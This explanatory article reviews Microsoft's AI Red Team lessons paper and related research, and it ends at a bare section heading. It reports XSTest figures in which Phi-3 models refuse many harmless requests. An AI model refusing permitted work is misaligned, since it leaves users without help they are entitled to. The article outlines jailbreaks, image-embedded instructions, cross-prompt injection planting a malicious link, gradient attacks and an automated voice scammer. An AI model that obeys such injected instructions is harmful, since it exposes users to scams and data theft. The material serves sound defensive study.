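# Blake Bullwinkel and the lessons of red teaming generative AI at Microsoft

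## Bullwinkel, the Microsoft team and how the report describes an attack

Blake Bullwinkel is a researcher on Microsoft's AI Red Team, the group that tries to break the company's AI products before customers get them. In January 2025 Bullwinkel and 25 colleagues, among them Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, published what the team had learned from that work. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, set out a fixed scheme for describing attacks and failures, which they call a threat model ontology, and drew eight lessons. In paraphrase:

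1. Understand what a system can do and where people use it.
2. Breaking an AI system does not take gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal numbers to compute an input that forces a chosen output.
3. Red teaming is a different activity from running safety benchmarks, which score models on a fixed set of test inputs.
4. Automation helps a team cover more of the possible risks.
5. Human judgment remains crucial.
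6. Responsible-AI harms, Microsoft's term for harmful content or treatment such as hate speech or bias, are common and hard to measure.
7. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
8. The work of securing an AI system never ends.

Public sources give only an outline of Bullwinkel's career. On its author page, *Blake Bullwinkel posts*, Microsoft describes the work as stress-testing models under adversarial conditions to reduce near-term risks and inform sturdier designs later. An earlier paper, *DEQGAN* (Bullwinkel, Randle and colleagues, 2022), is from a different field. It solved differential equations with a pair of competing neural networks, one proposing solutions and the other learning to judge them, and its title page gives Bullwinkel a Harvard address. TechBuzz News (2025), reporting on a lecture Bullwinkel gave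 at Utah Valley University, mentions a job as a data scientist before the move to the AI Red Team. By 2024 Bullwinkel was working on the safety of Phi-3, a family of Microsoft language models, one of them small enough to run on a phone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) lists Bullwinkel first among the AI Red Team's contributors. Bullwinkel still works with the team and in November 2026 co-wrote *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), about poisoned training data that turns coding agents against their users.

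### What red teaming means for an AI system

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) defines a red team in computer security as a group that simulates an adversary's attacks so that defenders can learn how to protect a system in real operation. AI red teaming applies the same idea to AI systems but covers more. Microsoft counts safety risks to users as well as security holes, and tests the whole product rather than the model alone. In a commercial product, the model works alongside databases, search tools, filters and payment systems, any of which can fail. In CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Dane Sherrets of the security firm HackerOne compares the model to an engine and advises testers to "red team the entire car". An attack on an AI system may work once in a hundred tries or ninety times, as Sherrets also points out, so a tester learns very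 little from a single attempt.

Two kinds of attack come up throughout the team's work. The first is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker is the user. For example, someone who wants instructions for a crime might present the request as part of a story to get the model to comply.

In a cross-prompt injection, also known as indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The victim is usually the person using the model. The attack works because an LLM receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the outside document as text, and often fails to distinguish instructions from content it should only process.

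### From classical security to generative AI

Microsoft set up the AI Red Team in 2018, building on security testing it already did. (CSO Online gives 2019, but Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded and still leads the team, says 2018.) At first the team looked for ordinary software vulnerabilities and for evasion attacks on classical machine-learning models. Those models sort or score their inputs, and an evasion attack alters an input just enough that the model misjudges it, so that a malware detector, for example, accepts a malicious file. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 the team's job would have been to emulate nation-state hackers.

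The attacks the team had built for earlier models did not work on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and Siva Kumar recalls that "we had to retool completely". Microsoft launched its AI-powered Bing Chat in February 2023 and went on to connect language models to email, documents and other software. Each connection gave attackers another way in. The models could also write hate speech or give dangerous advice without a break-in, so the team's operations shifted steadily towards responsible-AI harms while continuing to cover application security. The number of products also grew beyond what people could test by hand, and the team built PyRIT, an open-source Python framework that automates parts of the work.

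Between 2021 and October 2024, the team completed more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins (add-ons that connect an assistant to another service) and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. In a column for SC Media, Siva Kumar writes that the work covered every flagship Copilot and every release of the Phi models.

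Few organisations could match that much testing, but it has limits as evidence for general lessons. About three quarters of the products were systems built around a model, so the team would mostly find faults in whole applications. The team also did all the work for one company. The paper describes five cases in detail but gives no count of how often each kind of flaw appeared in the other operations, so a reader cannot tell whether the five are typical or just the most instructive.

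### The parts of the ontology

An ontology here is a fixed list of five parts that the team has to fill in for every finding. Microsoft presents it as a way to interpret and share safety and security findings together. The team needs this because its findings range from stolen passwords to a chatbot that handles a distressed person badly.

The system is whatever the team is testing, either a bare model or a complete application. The actor is the person the team is pretending to be.

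The methods are called tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), a term from military and security usage. A tactic is a broad stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance. A technique is a way to carry out that stage, such as scanning a network or jailbreaking a model. The procedure is the sequence of steps someone else would need to reproduce the attack. Where possible, the team matches tactics and techniques to two public catalogues kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK covers conventional cyberattacks, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. This lets a security engineer who has never worked on AI recognise the parts of an unfamiliar attack that they already know.

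The weakness is the flaw in the system that lets the attack succeed. The impact is what happens as a result, and the team sorts impacts into two types, security and safety. Security impacts include stolen data, leaked credentials and an intruder gaining higher privileges. Safety impacts are responsible-AI harms, and the team works out their categories with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends the user an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and put a malicious link in its answer. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the answer includes the link, which appears to come from a trusted tool.

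The system is the whole assistant, including its inbox access. Testing the language model alone could miss the problem, because it would have no email from strangers to process. The actor is the scammer, and the technique is cross-prompt injection. The tactic would be something like initial access, since sending an email is enough to get text to the model. The procedure would be written steps for composing the message and checking that it works. The weakness is that the model distinguishes poorly between instructions and data. The impact depends on where the link leads. It might install malicious software on the user's computer or steal private data.

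Filling in the parts separately helps engineers choose between repairs. A filter that catches this particular email addresses the procedure but not the weakness, so the next scammer only has to word the message differently. Removing the assistant's ability to display outside links wouldn't fix the weakness either, but it would reduce the impact. An engineer who reads only "the assistant showed a bad link" can't make that choice.

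### Why the actor may be harmless

The scammer means harm, but an actor in the ontology does not have to. The team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. CSO Online describes a case from outside Microsoft that a scheme limited to attackers would miss. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, a customer relied on it, and the airline ended up in court. In the ontology's terms, the actor was a customer with a question, the weakness was the model's tendency to make things up, and the impact fell first on the customer and then on the company.

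Siva Kumar's team has a persona between the scammer and the innocent customer, "a teenager with a potty mouth", who is curious and has time to spare but no special skill. For Phi-3, the team used two levels of adversary. The "low-skilled adversary" was a typical chatbot user who simply asked for harmful content. The "intermediate adversary" tried to get round the safety training with publicly known jailbreaks, simple encodings or a conversation that built up to the request gradually. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* bases these personas on the most common ways users might draw out such content, so neither resembles a state hacking unit.

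The fit is imperfect when the user is harmless, because the slot for tactics, techniques and procedures then holds only a description of normal use and the vocabulary still leans towards attack. But to fill the slot for the actor, a tester has to state whose behaviour the test is supposed to represent, and that matters a great deal for what a finding is worth.

### Lesson 1: start from the impact

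The first lesson is about choosing what to look for at the start of an operation. Bullwinkel and colleagues begin planning with impact, the last element in the ontology. They consider what the system can do and where people use it, ask what harm could result, and then work backwards to the ways someone could cause it. They think a team that starts from its favourite attacks is less likely to find anything tied to a real risk.

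Capability matters because attackers can exploit what a model is able to do. Larger models can often read text in base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits, so an attacker can use it to get a forbidden request past a safety filter. A small model may not be able to read the encoded text. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such a model "capability constrained" and think testing it with elaborate encodings is probably a waste of effort. They may have learned this from experience, because the team's own tests of the small Phi-3 models included base64 and similar encodings. Bullwinkel made the same point about encoded requests in the Utah lecture. Similarly, a model with only a rudimentary grasp of chemical or biological weapons may not need testing as a source of advice on them.

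Their less obvious example is instruction following. While testing Phi-3, the team found that the larger models were generally better at doing what users told them. This makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak, since a jailbreak is itself a set of instructions. Siva Kumar puts the general finding more bluntly in the SC Media column, writing that smaller models are typically safer.

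The published numbers for Phi-3 do not show that pattern. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* includes an automated test in which one AI system tries, over several turns, to talk the model out of its safety training, and GPT-4 grades the answers for harm. The smallest model, with 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), gave an at least somewhat harmful answer in 12.3% of samples. The rate was 10.7% for the 7-billion model and 11.1% for the 14-billion model. These are finished models, after several rounds of safety training meant to remove this behaviour, so the figures do not refute what the testers saw during that training. They suggest that safety training can cancel out any extra risk that comes with size. The claim about instruction-following rests on the team's experience, so "may" is the right verb for it. A model's size alone is also an unreliable guide to its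 capability, because small models keep improving.

The other half of the lesson, which concerns where people use the system, is easier to defend because it needs hardly any data. The same LLM can help a novelist and summarise patient records, and an invented detail that is welcome in the novel could mislead a doctor if it appeared in the records. The model and its weakness are the same in both cases and only the impact differs, so testing the model alone cannot establish how dangerous it is. A system also does not have to be advanced to do damage. In Utah, Bullwinkel discussed VioGén, a Spanish tool that predicts the risk of repeated domestic violence. According to TechBuzz News, it had misclassified nearly half of the highest-risk cases as low priority.

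Working backwards from impacts is difficult because somebody has to think of them first. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the Def Con hacker conference, has called red teaming "B.S." partly for this reason. Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) reports his argument that a small team, at Microsoft or anywhere else, will always miss some use or edge case. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that anticipating impacts is often hard, and Lesson 1 offers only its two questions as help. The team has since brought in a wider range of people. Its staff now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in bioweapons, and Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, describes an alliance with outside universities, researchers and regional experts. This wider group should miss fewer impacts. It will still miss some if Cattell is right,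 but Lesson 1 doesn't require the team to anticipate every one.

### Reception

The first version of *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* appeared at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its eighth lesson was that AI safety and security will never be "solved". By January 2025 the authors had softened this to say that the work will never be complete, which leaves more room for progress.

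Most of the trade press focused on a single lesson. SecurityWeek's *AI Won't Take This Job* led with the need for human testers, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tested 100 AI tools and found hackers don't need complex math* led with the success of simple attacks. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Microsoft Research*, The Register focused on the claim that AI systems can never be fully secure. The security writer Bruce Schneier listed all eight lessons in Schneier on Security's *On Generative AI Security* (2025) and found them "more useful" than the three takeaways in Microsoft's own announcement. Some of his readers were less impressed, and one called the list banal. Siva Kumar had wanted to avoid that charge. He told CRN's *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable* that the time for "high-level principles" was over and that customers would now ask for tools and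 frameworks.

The ontology offered as a framework has drawn much less attention than the lessons. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it a step towards common standards for reporting findings, admit that single frameworks are often too restrictive, and invite other teams to use the parts that suit them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites Microsoft's announcement, but no team outside the company appears to have published findings using the ontology.

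## Case reports: simple attacks, old software flaws and the cost of breaking in

Under Lesson 1, a red team starts from the possible harm and works backwards. Lessons 2 and 7 cover how attackers can get in, and Lesson 8 covers how far a defender can block those routes. The evidence for Lessons 2, 7 and 8 comes mostly from single operations, which can show that an attack is possible but not how often it would work or whether another attack would have worked better.

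### What a gradient-based attack needs

A gradient is a set of numbers that measures how a small change in each part of the input would shift the model's output. The best-known gradient-based attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a short string of filler to a forbidden request. The attacker's program uses the gradient to estimate which swaps in the filler would make a compliant answer more likely, tests them, keeps the best and repeats the process. The finished string often looks like gibberish.

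To compute a gradient, the attacker needs the model's parameters, and most commercial products return only answers. The search is also slow. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual settings for GCG as 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, for a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper calls current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable", although the method worked very well against image classifiers. It explains that an attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly but has to swap one word for another in text, and a small change in wording can alter the model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably.

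Bullwinkel and colleagues claim that in their operations, "basic" techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. They add that hand-written jailbreaks circulate far more widely on online forums than computed ones, and that a model is usually one of several components in a system, so an attacker can also target the others.

### Two operations done by hand

In case study 1, the team tested whether a vision language model, which takes a picture and a text prompt and answers in text, would help with illegal activities. The model usually refused when testers typed a malicious request, but often complied when they put the instructions on the picture instead. The safety training had evidently covered typed text better than text in images.

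The case study gives no measurements beyond the words "usually" and "often." The testers tried a variety of techniques before settling on this one, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say whether any of those techniques used gradients. The case therefore shows that a crude attack was enough, but not that it matched a sophisticated one.

The other operation extracted private user data in three stages. Testers first used prompt injections in a low-resource language, one with little text for models to learn from, to identify the application's internal Python functions. They then used a cross-prompt injection to generate a script that would run those functions. Finally, they executed the script and extracted the data. They wrote all the injections by hand, so this operation supports the lesson better than the picture does. As with the email assistant, a team that spent its time computing gibberish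 strings against the bare model would have missed this attack.

The team gave a talk on the same material at BlueHat India, a Microsoft security conference. The abstract for *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024) mentions a simple jailbreak that could have deleted tables from a live, Copilot-enabled company database.

### A hundred phishing pages

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, as evidence about real criminals, and adapt its title to say that "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". The second half of that line goes beyond the study's evidence. Its three cases are a phishing detector, Facebook's spam filters and a contest in evading phishing detectors, and none of them involves prompting a chatbot.

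Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to spot pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined 100 of the others and tried to work out what each phisher had done. The phishers had used tricks that have been known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the tally: altered styling of the company's name on 25 pages, blurry logos on 23, cropping on 20, stretched logos on 11, masking on 3, and several similar tricks.

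Bullwinkel and colleagues say the pages successfully evaded the classifier, which is a little too strong. According to Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, a commercial detector of this type blocks a page if it has high confidence that the page imitates a brand. If its confidence is low, it lets the page through as harmless, and anything in between goes to a human analyst. The 100 pages came from this middle group, so the detector had neither blocked them automatically nor passed them as safe.

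If a phisher had used gradients to make a page look entirely harmless, and succeeded, the page would have scored low and never entered the sample. The sample therefore favored evasion that only partly worked. The researchers also had to infer each phisher's method from a screenshot, and Yuan and colleagues point out that only the phisher could confirm it. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides with the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

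The contest is stronger evidence because all entrants had the same task of getting phishing pages past a detector they could not see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Newer work has not filled the gap. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients for this purpose, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new investigation.

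### Later comparisons of people, programs and gradients

Nasr and colleagues come closest to the comparison that Lesson 2 lacks. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections using gradients, reinforcement learning (a program that learns from its own successes), automated search, and people in an online competition with more than 500 entrants. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. On a subset of scenarios that both people and automated search attempted, the people collectively broke every one and the search broke 69%. The gradient attack reached 96% against one defence, but reinforcement learning reached 98% against the same defence without needing the model's internals.

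The results favour Lesson 2, with some caveats. "Collectively" means that the humans were credited with a success if any one of hundreds of people succeeded, which is a generous way to score them against a single program. The researchers also chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, so their figures do not rank the methods in general. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so the results do not take cost into account.

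In a larger data set, by contrast, automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) covers 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges on Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although the manual successes were typically about five times faster. Only 5.2% of users automated anything. They were probably among the more skilled, so part of the gap may reflect the people rather than the tools. The best automation tried variations methodically and kept track of them, which doesn't require gradients.

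Lesson 2 treats two contrasts as one, simple versus gradient-based attacks and handmade versus automated attacks. The evidence for the first is fairly good, since attackers have seldom needed gradients to break a language model. The evidence for the second is mixed, and Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves recommend automation in Lesson 4.

The argument from access also has an exception in Microsoft's own Phi-3 models, which anyone can download and compute gradients through. Yet the team's test scenarios in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* include no gradient-based attack. That is a real omission for an open model, however rare such attacks are in practice.

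### Old flaws in new products

Lesson 7 is that LLMs make existing security risks worse and add new ones. Case study 5 is an example of the first. The team found that an AI video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source tool for handling video files. That version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server inside a company's network to send requests to systems the attacker can't reach directly. An attacker could have used a specially made video file to expose internal resources and gain higher privileges. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access.

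Every technique in the case comes from the catalogue of conventional attacks, and none involves the AI model. A video site without AI could have had the same flaw. The case is a good reason to check an AI product's ordinary software, but it is not evidence that LLMs amplify security risks. The BlueHat abstract also gives traditional failures "top billing", with login credentials left in Copilot source code as one example.

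*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) describes a leak that supports that claim more strongly. Chat assistants send their answers one token at a time so that the user can read along. Encryption hides the letters but not the size of each packet, which reveals the length of the token. An eavesdropper on the network can therefore get a list of word lengths. Those lengths can fit many sentences. Even a short sentence with two unknown nouns of four and five letters has 795,600 grammatical solutions. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn the lengths into sentences, using the previous sentence as context and sample chats to learn the assistant's usual phrasing.

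Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the attack let an adversary "accurately reconstruct" encrypted responses. It reconstructed 29% of them and revealed the topic of 55%. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were both vulnerable. Spying on encrypted traffic by its size is an old technique, but LLMs made it more dangerous because they send text in such small pieces and because an eavesdropper can use an LLM to decode them. Safety training could not have fixed the flaw, which was in how the responses were transmitted.

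*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers the topic of a user's prompt from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. It works even when tokens are grouped before being sent, which hides their individual lengths. The attack does not recover the text, but the topic alone may be damaging for someone asking about an illness or a lawsuit.

### Assume any output

The new risk in Lesson 7 is mainly cross-prompt injection. Many products are vulnerable to it because they use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. The team has used cross-prompt injection in various operations to change a model's behaviour and to extract private data. Cleaning the input helps, as does training a model to rank the developer's instructions above a document's, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think such measures only reduce the risk.

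From this they conclude that designers should assume an LLM that receives untrusted input "will produce arbitrary output", and that it will reveal any private information in that input. Designers of the email assistant that a scammer's message can steer should therefore expect its filter to fail at some point, and should prevent the assistant from sending data to an outside address merely because the model wrote a link.

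The rule makes sense as a worst case to design for, though it would be false as a prediction, since models handle most untrusted text without incident. The results of Nasr and colleagues are a good practical argument for it, because they show that a defence with a near-perfect score on known attacks may still fail against someone who studies it.

### The price of an attack

If no defence is certain, a defender can still aim to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it, a goal Lesson 8 takes from the economics of computer security. A burglar with enough time and tools can open any safe, but few will spend a month on one that holds fifty dollars. Safety training likewise makes a jailbreak take more work by lowering the chance of a bad output, though it doesn't bring that chance to zero.

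Bullwinkel and colleagues also use cost to explain Lesson 2. Most models are currently cheap to jailbreak, so attackers have no reason to pay for elaborate attacks. This implies, though Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say so, that Lesson 2 may stop being true. If defenders stop the cheap attacks, the elaborate ones become worth trying, and a red team that had stopped practising them would be unprepared.

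Simple attacks can have drawbacks for the attacker. In experiments with 470 people, Yuan and colleagues found that users recognised the real evasive phishing pages more easily than ordinary ones, so whatever helped the pages past the detector may have lost the phishers some victims. Neither Lesson 8 nor any of the case studies estimates how much money or time an attack takes. Academic papers rarely do either. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking and defending machine learning and found three that gave a cost in dollars.

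### What the impossibility result proves

The cost argument rests on a claim by Bullwinkel and colleagues that for any output an LLM has a non-zero probability of generating, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They cite one theoretical paper and one experimental paper.

The theory is from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

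P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone prompts the model. Safety training makes α small. The proof needs three assumptions: α is above zero, the bad part keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt, and the two parts write differently enough for a reader to tell them apart. The number β measures that difference per sentence. Given all this, there is a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour within any chosen distance ε of the bad part's, and its length in sentences is

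(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

Each sentence in the style of the bad part is evidence that the text comes from the bad part, so the model shifts weight toward it. After enough of these sentences, the bad part dominates even when α is tiny.

Wolf and colleagues prove this for kinds of behaviour, such as being disagreeable, not for exact outputs. The difference is large because language models give almost every string of words some tiny probability, so Lesson 8, taken literally, would mean that a prompt exists to produce each of them. The experimental evidence is also narrower than Lesson 8's claim. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) got a small open model to return a chosen web address and reveal its hidden instructions, but these examples don't establish a general rule. They computed the inputs with GCG, so Lesson 8 relies on the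 kind of attack that Lesson 2 calls impractical.

The theorem also gives little indication of how hard an attack is to carry out. It gives the length of a prompt that exists, but an attacker still has to find it. The proof builds the prompt by drawing sentences from the bad part of the model, which nobody can extract. For their experiments, Wolf and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model to behave badly and drew sentences from that. The formula leaves out failed attempts, filters around the model and the risk that the provider closes the attacker's account.

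If prompt length measured the cost of an attack, the theorem would count against Lesson 8. With the values that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's LLaMA models, and ε set at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of between one and seven sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times less likely would add no more than about a sentence and a half. Wolf and colleagues also found signs that safety training makes the bad part more distinct, which would shorten the prompt, though they leave this as a conjecture. So the claim that safety training makes jailbreaks expensive has to rest on practical experience rather than on the theorem.

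### Repeated repairs on Phi-3

Lesson 8 draws on the training of Phi-3. Microsoft's engineers assembled safety examples, trained the model on them, measured the result and passed promising versions to the AI Red Team, whose findings shaped the next set of examples. Several rounds of this "break-fix" cycle cut harmful answers to a collection of the red team's own prompts by 75% on average.

That is a substantial improvement, but the prompts came from the same team whose findings had guided the repairs. A lower score on them does not show how well the model would resist new kinds of attack, and Nasr and colleagues found that scores on fixed sets of attacks can be badly misleading. A later model in the family, Phi-3.5-MoE, resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages the team tried, but role-play over several turns still worked against it in each of them.

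The repairs also inconvenience users, because the models refuse some harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless and harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 model refused 96.5% of the harmful ones and 26.4% of the harmless ones. The 14-billion-parameter model refused fewer of both, at 79.0% of the harmful requests and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Defenders who want to raise attackers' costs have to decide how much to inconvenience everyone else.

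### Regulation, buffer overflows and "technical problems"

Bullwinkel and colleagues think regulation can also raise the cost of attacks, by requiring companies to follow strict security practices and by threatening attackers with punishment. They offer no example of a law that has done so for AI. They also say that even a system guaranteed to follow an agreed set of rules would need further work, because people change the rules.

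For these reasons, Bullwinkel and colleagues criticise Safe Superintelligence Inc., the company that Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy launched in 2024. Its founding letter describes safety and capabilities as "technical problems to be solved" through engineering and science. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it unrealistic to think that technical advances alone could guarantee safety, and say the idea overlooks economics, repeated repair and regulation. In the workshop wording of Lesson 8, they had used the same verb as the letter to say that safety is never "solved".

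The letter can be read more charitably. The passage Bullwinkel and colleagues quote contains neither "alone" nor "guarantee", and a company may describe its own task as technical without denying that laws matter. There is also a case for treating safety as a technical problem. The cost argument applies to an outside attacker with a budget, but a company that hopes to build superintelligence has to worry about what the system might do unprompted, and raising an attacker's costs does not help with that. Repeated repair works only if people survive each failure and learn from it, which is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot but much less so for a system far more capable than its makers. The theorem does not rule out a technical solution either, because it covers training that makes bad behaviour rare, not a method that removes it altogether. No one has such a method, so the argument Bullwinkel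 and colleagues make is sound for present products.

Their own forecast is fairly hopeful. They expect prompt injection to become less of a problem, as buffer overflows did. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, which lets an attacker overwrite adjacent memory. These flaws were a leading way to break into computers in the early 2000s. They still occur, but layers of protection and more careful design have made them much less of a problem. Most of that progress was technical, which somewhat supports Safe Superintelligence's side of the argument.

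The comparison may also be too reassuring. A program can check the length of its data before writing it to memory, but no comparable test exists for whether a sentence in an email is an instruction. Spotlighting, a defence whose inventors include three of Bullwinkel's co-authors on the lessons paper, tries to mark the boundary between instructions and data for the model. Nasr and colleagues found that standard attacks got past it as little as 1% of the time, but that their adaptive search did so more than 95% of the time.

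## Human judgment and measurement: harms that benchmarks miss

Spotlighting's good results against known attacks poorly predicted its performance against new ones, and Lesson 3 is about a similar weakness in tests for harmful content. A safety benchmark might measure how many of several hundred harmful requests a model refuses. Every model gets the same requests, so developers can compare models or check whether a new version has got worse.

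Bullwinkel and colleagues give two reasons why red teaming differs from benchmarking. A benchmark measures only harms that somebody has already defined, but a model with a new ability, such as persuading people, may do harm that nobody has written test inputs for. Benchmarks also tend to ignore where people will use a system. The novelist's assistant and the summariser of patient records from Lesson 1 would get the same score if they ran on the same model. Someone could write a benchmark for patient records, and Bullwinkel and colleagues favour benchmarks built around particular tasks, but they claim that no single set of benchmarks can fully assess a system's safety.

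Bullwinkel and his colleagues regard benchmarks and red teaming as complementary. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models. Red teaming takes much more human effort but can find new kinds of harm, which new benchmarks can then measure. At Microsoft, partner teams run established benchmarks such as DecodingTrust and Toxigen, and the AI Red Team looks for harms those benchmarks miss. On the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, calls the team an "indicator light" and leaves the "full workup" to measurement and evaluation.

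### A scam call without a victim

The newest LLMs may be more persuasive than earlier chatbots, so in case study 2 the team examined whether one could run a spoken scam without human help. Testers jailbroke the model so it would accept the task, gave it information about persuasion, and linked it to speech software. The system could then listen to a person and answer in a realistic voice.

The test showed that someone could build an automated scammer from available parts and that the model's safety training didn't prevent it. The team reports no trial on potential victims, so whether the scammer would succeed is unknown. The case study's "impact" entry, which describes a user falling for the scam and losing money or having their identity stolen, is therefore a prediction. Testing that prediction would take volunteers and a comparison with human callers. Even a low success rate might not be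 reassuring, since an automated caller could try thousands of people at little cost.

### What PyRIT automates

Lesson 4 recommends automation as a way to cover more of the possible harms. PyRIT, the team's framework, has four main kinds of component:

- Prompt sets supply the test requests.
- Converters rewrite the requests, for instance in another encoding.
- Attack strategies decide what to send next. In one of them, called PAIR, a second model keeps rewording the request in response to the target's answers.
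- Scorers grade what comes back, including output other than text.

A tester using PyRIT picks a goal, combines the components that suit it and can add new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use it too, because it can automatically jailbreak a target using uncensored versions of powerful models.

Automation also makes repetition cheap, which matters because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer to some question in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing the failure at least once in 50 attempts is

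1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

If a model gave a dangerous answer to a question 1% of the time, a tester who asked it 50 times by hand would probably see nothing wrong. A 95% chance of catching the failure takes 299 attempts, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate. If a million customers each asked the question once, about 10,000 of them would get the dangerous answer.

Microsoft has since built a second tool, RAMPART, on top of PyRIT. According to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026), PyRIT is more for security researchers who probe a system after it is built. With RAMPART, Microsoft wants to make safety "a continuous engineering discipline rather than a periodic checkpoint".

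### Where the team wants people

More attempts mean more answers to grade, and Lesson 5 warns against taking people out of the process. In the team's experience, a model can make simple judgments, such as whether an answer contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. Models were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. In several operations, the team had to ask subject experts to assess content that neither its own staff nor a model could.

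Cultural knowledge is another gap, because most training data and safety tests are in English. The team tested Phi-3.5 in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Microsoft had done the safety training only in English, yet refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other three "surprisingly well". But all four languages have a great deal of text for models to learn from, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say the result needs checking in languages with less.

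Figures in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) support that caution. GPT-4o graded a Llama 3 model's answers to harmful prompts, about 315 in each of ten languages. It marked 9 answers as unsafe in English and 129 in Swahili. The amount of training text can't fully explain the difference, since Italian had 52 and Bengali only 39. The paper is about a kind of retraining that made models less safe, so these figures may not describe the model as Meta released it. Translated prompts also miss any harm that exists only in a particular culture or political setting, so Bullwinkel and colleagues want people from many backgrounds to help redefine the harms for each place.

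Their third reason for needing people is emotional judgment, as in case study 3. Testers held multi-turn conversations with chatbots while playing users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one, one seeking mental-health advice and one who spoke of self-harm. The team is working with Microsoft Research and specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for such tests. The guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms to the user by severity.

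Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how the chatbots behaved, so the case explains why the team wants human judgment but not how often chatbots fail people in distress. The case study lists "defense evasion" among the tactics of a distressed user, which shows that the ontology leans towards attacks. Microsoft has since introduced policies for sensitive conversations between people and AI, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

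The work is hard on testers, who see a lot of disturbing material. In Lesson 5, Bullwinkel and colleagues call for procedures that let testers step away and for mental-health support. Automation doesn't entirely remove this exposure. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, had models write and grade thousands of attacks, but the researchers who reviewed the output still had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm.

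### Three unknowns after a harmful answer

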